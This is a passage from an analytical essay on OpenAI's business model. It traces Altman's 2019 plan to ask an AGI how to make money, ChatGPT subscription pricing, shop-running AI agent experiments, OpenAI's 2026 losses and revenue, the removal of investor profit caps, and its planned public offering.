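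OpenAI sold access to a general tool and left the uses to its customers, whereas most companies have to choose a use and then find people who want it. It hoped for "tools and services that are hard to imagine today". By September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, it had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API (OpenAI, 2020).

ChatGPT followed in November 2022, free of charge. *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a later interview in which Altman said OpenAI launched it "with no business model or thoughts for a business model". In December 2022, he told colleagues at a meeting that he would consider any idea for how to pay for it, "but we can't go on". In 2019 he had planned to ask an AGI roughly this question. OpenAI tested prices of $20 and $42 a month and chose $20 because people thought $42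 was "a little too much". It began selling the subscription in February 2023. Altman said nobody had done a rigorous pricing study.

Altman himself chose the price of the next subscription, ChatGPT Pro, which went on sale in late 2024 at $200 a month. He expected it to make money. In January 2025 he said OpenAI was losing money on Pro, which he called an "insane thing", because people used it much more than expected.

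### Altman's verdict in 2023

In January 2023, a few weeks before the first subscription went on sale, Loizos read the 2019 remark back to Altman in an interview for StrictlyVC. He answered that "in some sense that's what's happening". He said OpenAI had built a "deeply imperfect" system and could not work out how to make money from it. It then offered the system to others through the API, and they "figured out all these things to do" by playing around with it. Altman admitted that this was "not quite" the same as asking the system how to make money and having it explain, but he thought things had not "gone totally the other direction either".

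This is a generous reading of what he said in 2019. He said then that OpenAI would first build a generally intelligent system, but in 2023 he told Loizos that "we don't have an actual AGI". He also said that the system would find the way to make money, whereas in his new account developers found it. People often find uses for a general technology that its inventors did not foresee, as they did with the spreadsheet on the personal computer, but that is different from the technology finding those uses itself.

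Even the developers deserve less credit than Altman gave them. Earlier in the same interview, he said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available through the API for about ten months before OpenAI built ChatGPT. OpenAI believed people would want to use such models through dialogue, and it "kept trying to convince people to build it". Nobody quite did, so OpenAI built it. The idea that made OpenAI famous therefore came from its own staff, even though outside developers had access to the technology.

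Altman also judged the plan before OpenAI had charged anyone for ChatGPT. When Loizos suggested that OpenAI had obviously found a way to make some revenue by licensing its models, he replied, "Not much. We're very early."

Altman can fairly claim that one part of his 2019 plan worked, the decision to put off the business question. OpenAI spent its first years building systems that could do many things, without knowing who would pay for them, and it later found customers. That supports the value of general technology, but it isn't evidence that an AI system can come up with a good business idea.

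### Could an AI system answer the question?

Taken literally, the plan needs a system that can find a way to make money and carry it out. Researchers have tested this on a much smaller scale by putting AI agents in charge of shops.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Later that year, newer models with better tools ran the shop, and it mostly stopped losing money.

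Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. In the original 2025 results, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory over five runs, while a human who tried it once finished with $844. But even the best models had runs in which they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered.

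Much more capable models have come out since these results. The results are also only loosely relevant to Altman's plan, because a model could run a small business well without being able to do what he expected. The agents were given a shop or a vending machine to run, whereas Altman expected his system to choose the business as well, and to earn enough to repay investors up to a hundred times over.

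### OpenAI's finances in 2026

OpenAI projected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion for 2024, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Its revenue and loss in a single quarter are now each larger than those full-year figures. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) takes the figures below from press reports on what OpenAI told investors.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
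|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss leaves out the shares OpenAI gives its staff as pay. These came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), and including them brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion.

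Growth may have stalled since then. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its current pace, was about $50 billion. That was the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than OpenAI had hoped, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. His sources mainly blame the disappointing reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

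OpenAI's revenue comes from ordinary sources. Brockman said in November that more than half of it came from sales to businesses. ChatGPT has also carried advertisements since February 2026, though Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). In August, OpenAI said its advertising business was on track to earn $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of its annualized revenue.

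Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million. The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the cost of selling AI doesn't fully explain OpenAI's losses.

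OpenAI now has revenue, which Loizos had asked how it would get, but it still spends more than it earns, and investors cover the difference. In March 2026 they put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports. That round was about twelve times OpenAI's revenue in its best quarter. In early November, OpenAI received the first $11 billion of another round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

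### What became of the caps

OpenAI lowered the caps for later investors, as it had planned. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The lower cap made the offer far less attractive to anyone who still thought OpenAI was unlikely to succeed. An investor who wants 20 percent a year and expects to wait ten years needs a 6 percent chance of success if the cap is 100 times the investment, but a 69 percent chance if it is nine times. By 2021, OpenAI had a product on sale and could find investors who were that confident or had other reasons to invest.

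The same post cites reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. After ten such increases, a cap of 100 times the investment would be 619 times, and after twenty it would be 3,834 times. For an investor who wants 20 percent a year, the maximum payout would have held its value from 2025 on, however late AGI arrived, and OpenAI Nonprofit would have borne the cost.

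In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and removed the caps, giving investors ordinary shares with no limit on what they could earn. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for 26 percent of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Angry critics had asked in 2019 what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap to 1,000 times, and in the end little stopped it from removing the caps entirely.

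Whether this was a bad deal for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, where *V* is the total available to distribute and *C* is the most that all the capped investors and employees could ever have received. If *V* was smaller than *C*, it would have received nothing. With 26 percent of the shares, it receives 0.26 × *V*. The caps are better for the nonprofit only when *V* is more than *C* / 0.74, or about 1.35 times *C*. If *C* were $1 trillion, for example, *V* would have to be more than about $1.35 trillion.

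| Total to distribute | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The last row uses a value for OpenAI that Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, derives from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth. The table ignores any extra shares the foundation might receive and assumes that later investors do not dilute the foundation's 26 percent stake. The nonprofit gained in the outcomes where OpenAI becomes one of the world's largest companies, but it gave up most of its claim in the outcomes the caps were meant for, where OpenAI is worth far more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Obsolete quotes, called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He argued that the nonprofit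 should have received 20 to 40 percent for its control of the company alone, before counting its claim to profits above the caps.

Altman said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He presumably meant that competition made enormous profits less likely. Obsolete answered that investors who no longer expected such profits would have had little reason to care about the caps. This is convincing as far as investors' motives go. An investor can want a share of a $30 trillion OpenAI without thinking that outcome is likely, just as the first investors did not need to think AGI was likely.

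Investors had also gained much more bargaining power than they had in 2019. By 2025, OpenAI risked having to pay back $26.6 billion if they did not approve its new structure. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's control. The economist Luigi Zingales disputed that the old structure limited OpenAI's fundraising, and the sums it had already raised give his view some support.

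The attorneys general of California and Delaware required OpenAI to keep part of the original arrangement as a condition of their approval. The foundation appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On other questions, the directors have more room to consider profit than the 2019 board had.

### From paper gains to cash

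Altman made investors a soft promise of a return, and Microsoft's stake is the best guide to how far OpenAI has kept it. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion since 2019, according to Oninvest, and in October 2025 its 27 percent stake was valued at $135 billion. That is about ten times what it invested, over six years or less because much of the money went in after 2019. But the $135 billion is an estimate based on OpenAI's share price, and Microsoft would have to find buyers to turn its stake into cash.

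Microsoft does get some actual cash, because OpenAI pays it a share of revenue. The two companies have agreed to limit those payments to $38 billion in total. Even the full amount would be less than half of the $92 billion that Microsoft originally hoped to make from its investment, by Oninvest's account. (That hope was about seven times the $13 billion, which fits Altman's remark about single-digit caps.)

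For most investors, the most likely way to get cash is an initial public offering, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. Early investors can then usually sell their shares on the stock market, even if the company has never made a profit. Venture capital normally pays off this way. If OpenAI's first investors do well from such a sale, their return will come from people who buy shares in the hope that the company will succeed, rather than from money earned by an AGI.

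Altman used to resist taking OpenAI public. In June 2023 he said that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, it was likely to make some decisions "that public market investors would view very strangely" (Shin 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). In November 2025, just after the restructuring, he told a podcast that he was "a realist" and assumed OpenAI would go public someday, though it had no date in mind (Fortune 2025).

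By June 2026, OpenAI had confidentially filed for an initial public offering in the United States. Its advisers gave it a choice between listing sooner at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 to seek $1 trillion. Altman reportedly told them anything below $1 trillion was a "non-starter" (Business Today, 2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) also gives unsettled technology shares as a reason to delay.

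OpenAI has since found investors at a valuation above $1 trillion, but fewer than it wanted. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and was still trying to fill the round on December 1, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one financial adviser said no wealthy clients had shown interest. OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027.
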